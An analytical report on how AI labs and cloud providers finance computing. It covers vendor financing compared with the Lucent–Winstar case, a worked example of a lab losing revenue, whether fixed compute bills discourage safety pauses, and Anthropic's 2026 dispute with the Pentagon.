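In *vendor financing*, a supplier lends money to a customer or invests in it so that the customer can buy the supplier's products. Circular spending between clouds and labs is one form. Broadcom's agreement to accept notes from Anthropic as rent is a more traditional one.

The best-known warning comes from the telecoms boom of the late 1990s. In 1998 Lucent, a large US maker of telephone equipment, agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a young network company that would spend much of the money with Lucent. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001. A court later found that Lucent had used its power as a lender to make Winstar buy equipment long before Winstar needed it, which helped Lucent report higher sales. Many network companies failed around the same time. Their suppliers lost the loans and future orders at once, and then had to compete with their own used equipment,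 which the bankrupt companies' creditors sold cheaply.

Newsquawk's *Microsoft (MSFT) says AI sales mostly come from OpenAI, according to disclosures* makes a similar criticism of Microsoft, whose largest AI customer is also one of its investments. On this view, Microsoft has financed part of the AI revenue it reports.

Microsoft's investment seems to have funded a fairly small part of OpenAI's payments to Microsoft. By December 2025, Microsoft had paid in $11.7 billion of its $13 billion commitment to OpenAI, according to Game Industry Library's *Microsoft 10-Q Q3 FY2026 January 2026* (2026). That total, contributed over more than six years, is less than half of what Microsoft received from OpenAI in fiscal 2026 alone, so most of that year's payments must have come from OpenAI's customers and its other investors. The criticism that cloud providers fund their own revenue fits Amazon better,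 since its investment in OpenAI could pay for several years of OpenAI's purchases from Amazon.

Microsoft has also extended some credit to OpenAI. Prior reports that OpenAI owed Microsoft $6.0 billion at the end of June, about three months of payments at the year's average rate. The debt may consist of ordinary unpaid invoices, but it may also reflect the October 2025 agreement, which let OpenAI pay the revenue share over a longer period.

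Microsoft could survive losing OpenAI much more easily than Lucent could survive losing its customers. Microsoft's operating profit in fiscal 2026 was $155.2 billion, more than six times its revenue from OpenAI. Oracle and CoreWeave have also accepted very large orders from OpenAI but have much smaller profits to fall back on.

### Whether someone else would rent the machines

Cloud providers can reply that many other customers want their machines. Demand for Azure still exceeded supply in the quarter to September 2026, according to AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*, a summary of Microsoft's results. Azure's revenue grew by 48 percent even though outside suppliers delivered some capacity late.

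Replacing OpenAI would still take some time. If it brings in 70 percent of Microsoft's AI revenue, the other customers would have to more than triple their spending to replace that revenue. Revenue at Foundry, Microsoft's service for companies that build software with AI models, more than tripled in the year to September 2026. But that was during a boom, and a lab as large as OpenAI is most likely to fail when demand for AI is falling.

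Idle AI chips also lose value quickly, and one that sits unused for three years may have lost most of it. By contrast, the optical fibre that telecoms companies laid in the 1990s was still useful when demand caught up years later. About three-quarters of Microsoft's $45.2 billion of capital spending in the quarter to September went on short-lived equipment, mainly processors. Microsoft spreads the cost of servers over two to six years.

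Official bodies have worried mainly about debt. In its December 2025 Financial Stability Report, the Bank of England cited estimates that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over five years and that about half would need outside finance, mostly borrowing. It warned that lenders could lose money if the value of AI companies fell. Anthropic's suppliers now use this kind of finance. The $63 billion in financing that banks and investors arranged in October 2026 to buy Broadcom's chips depends on Anthropic paying rent for years.

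### An example: a lab loses 30 percent of its revenue

Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage. Many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, customers had contracts committing them to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, less than Anthropic sold in the second quarter alone. Anthropic has been offering lower prices to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments, which would shift some of its risk to them.

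Anthropic's obligations are much larger and firmer. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counted $630 billion of computing contracts and equipment leases in the October prospectus. Anthropic cannot cancel $441 billion of that, or about 70 percent.

Suppose a lab sells $50 billion of services a year and spends $25 billion on computing. That ratio is close to Anthropic's in the second quarter of 2026, when it took in $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on computing. The lab makes 40 percent of its sales through cloud marketplaces, which keep a quarter of those sales, or $5 billion. Staff and everything else cost $15 billion. That leaves a profit of $5 billion, or 10 percent of revenue, which was also Anthropic's adjusted margin in the first half of the year.

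Then a rival releases a better model, and the lab loses 30 percent of its sales. The table compares a lab that still owes its whole computing bill with one that can cancel 30 percent of it, as Anthropic could, according to Tully.

| $ billions a year | Before | After, with no way to cancel | After cancelling 30 percent of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 50 | 35 | 35 |
| Computing | −25 | −25 | −17.5 |
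| Marketplace fees | −5 | −3.5 | −3.5 |
| Staff and other costs | −15 | −15 | −15 |
| Profit or loss | 5 | −8.5 | −1 |
| Margin | 10% | −24% | −3% |

If a lab's revenue falls short, cancelling even a small portion of its computing commitments can offset most of the shortfall. This helps explain why Anthropic might accept a high price from SpaceXAI for computing that it can cancel on 90 days' notice.

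If the lab keeps its customers but has to cut its prices by 30 percent, being able to cancel doesn't help. It still needs just as many machines to answer the same number of requests, so it loses $8.5 billion under either kind of contract. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it may have to reduce prices.

If the lab lost $8.5 billion a year, $50 billion in cash would last almost six years and $10 billion would last about 14 months.

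The lab's partners would lose different amounts. Suppose one cloud provider owns 15 percent of the lab, collects all the marketplace fees and supplies $17.5 billion of computing a year that the lab cannot cancel. Another company owns no shares and supplies the remaining $7.5 billion under contracts the lab can cancel at short notice. Before revenue falls, investors value the lab at $1 trillion, or 20 times its revenue, slightly below the multiple they paid for Anthropic in November 2026. Afterwards they value it at $350 billion, or 10 times its lower revenue.

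| Who loses | While the lab can still pay | If the lab goes bankrupt and closes |
|---|---|---|
| Main provider, from computing | Nothing | $17.5 billion a year of sales, until it finds new customers |
| Main provider, from fees | $1.5 billion a year | $5 billion a year |
| Main provider, from its shares | $97.5 billion | $150 billion |
| Short-notice supplier | Up to $7.5 billion a year of sales, until it finds new customers | The same |
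| Other shareholders | $552.5 billion | $850 billion |

Shareholders immediately take by far the largest loss. The main provider's strict contract protects its computing sales for as long as the lab has cash, but it doesn't protect the value of the provider's shares. The supplier on a short-notice contract loses its customer first. This may be an advantage, because it can look for new tenants before a bankrupt lab's other machines come onto the market. A partner that receives 20 percent of sales, as Microsoft does, would get $7 billion a year instead of $10 billion.

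Anthropic could have covered its computing costs in the second quarter of 2026 even if its revenue had been 30 percent lower. It would have taken in $8.1 billion and spent $5.6 billion on computing. Two quarters earlier, it took in less than 70 cents in revenue for each dollar it spent on computing. That ratio improved quickly because revenue grew faster than computing costs, and it could worsen just as quickly if revenue stopped growing while new capacity kept arriving.

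### Whether fixed bills discourage caution

*Meet the father of Claude*, a profile by the investment company Inter Capital, describes Anthropic's finances as "a straightforward race" between sales and a fixed computing bill. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that it must grow its customer base and "expand revenue rapidly" to pay for its commitments. If so, it might seem unable to afford to delay a model for safety reasons or pause the training of a dangerous one. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* advises shareholders to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow Anthropic's releases or limit what it earns from its most capable models.

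Fixed computing bills add little to the cost of a delay. Suppose the lab in the example postpones a new model for three months and loses $3 billion of sales. It saves $0.3 billion in marketplace fees, so the delay costs it $2.7 billion. If it rented its computing by the hour, it would also save the cost of serving those customers, perhaps another $0.3 billion, but the delay would still cost it about $2.4 billion.

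Minimum payments matter more when a lab pauses training. Suppose the lab spends $20 billion a year of its computing budget on research and future models, about the same proportion as Anthropic, and a pause leaves half of that capacity idle for three months. The lab would save $2.5 billion if it rented by the hour, but nothing if it had minimum payments, unless it could use the machines to serve customers. Minimum payments therefore stop a lab from saving money in a bad year by training less. Because the lab owes the money anyway, another large training run also adds almost nothing to its computing costs.

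Fixed bills give a lab a reason to keep its chips busy, but during a pause it could use them for safety research. Testing a model thoroughly and studying how it works both take a lot of computing, and when a lab isn't paused, managers often have to weigh this work against projects that would earn money sooner.

Caution would probably cost the lab the most later, through competition. If it paused for a year while its rivals continued, customers who can leave without notice might well do so, and it could end up like the lab that lost 30 percent of its revenue. Its computing contracts would then turn a manageable setback into a large loss. Revenue targets like Google's would make this slightly worse by delaying new funding just when the lab wanted it.

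A reliable supply of computing power and a strong income can also make it easier for a lab to be cautious. A lab that has to raise money every few months needs impressive results to show investors. In 2022, for example, OpenAI sought $100 million of revenue to win Microsoft's next investment. After its November share sales, Anthropic expected to have enough cash to cover its minimum payments to Amazon, Google and Microsoft for about seven years. It has many other costs, but it could afford to delay a model by several months.

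Even if a lab has enough cash to slow down without going bankrupt, its managers may not want to. The money came from investors who expected fast growth. Employees own shares that would fall in value if growth slowed, and the people who run the lab could lose much of their wealth.

Anthropic has given up revenue before. In the summer of 2022 it had a working version of Claude but did not release it, partly because it feared starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and took the lead with consumers. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies with majority Chinese ownership, which Dario Amodei later said had cost it several hundred million dollars. That was a large sum for a company that had taken in $1.16 billion in the first half of the year.

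These decisions show that Anthropic will sometimes accept a real loss, but they are weaker evidence of what it would do now. In 2022 it had hardly any customers to lose and none of its present spending commitments. The 2025 decision cut off one group of buyers on national security grounds, but Anthropic could still develop new models and sell them to everyone else. Neither decision required it to stop growing while it owed hundreds of billions of dollars.

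### The Pentagon dispute

In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage or spy on military systems. He added that no company doing business with the military could do any commercial business with Anthropic.

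Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the military. Taken literally, Hegseth's statement would have made each of them choose between that work and Anthropic, which ran Claude largely on their machines and was already short of capacity. Anthropic could have become unable to serve any customers, while a lab with its own chips and data centres would have lost only some of them.

The formal designation followed in March and was narrower. Anthropic said it covered only the use of Claude in work under Pentagon contracts. All three cloud providers said they would keep offering Claude to customers for other work, and Microsoft filed a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the government.

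On 26 March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, under a different law, while it considered the case. In June Anthropic was still fighting in court over the label and the Pentagon's decision to end its contracts, according to Particle News' *Anthropic files confidential S-1 as it eyes a possible IPO*.

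The contract at the centre of the dispute was worth up to $200 million, about 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, so Anthropic could easily afford to lose it. The threat to its cloud supply was much more serious, and its managers held to their restrictions before they knew how the cloud providers would respond. The dispute is therefore better evidence that Anthropic was willing to take a commercial risk than the size of the contract suggests.

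The providers had financial reasons to interpret the order narrowly. Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth about $74 billion on paper at the end of March, and all three companies earned money by selling Claude. They also kept investing in Anthropic after the designation. A provider that owns part of a lab and profits from its growth has much more reason to defend it than one that only rents it computing capacity.

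A clear and lawful order would have left the cloud providers little choice but to comply, whatever their shares were worth. Buying from several clouds would not have helped Anthropic either, because the same order would have applied to all three.
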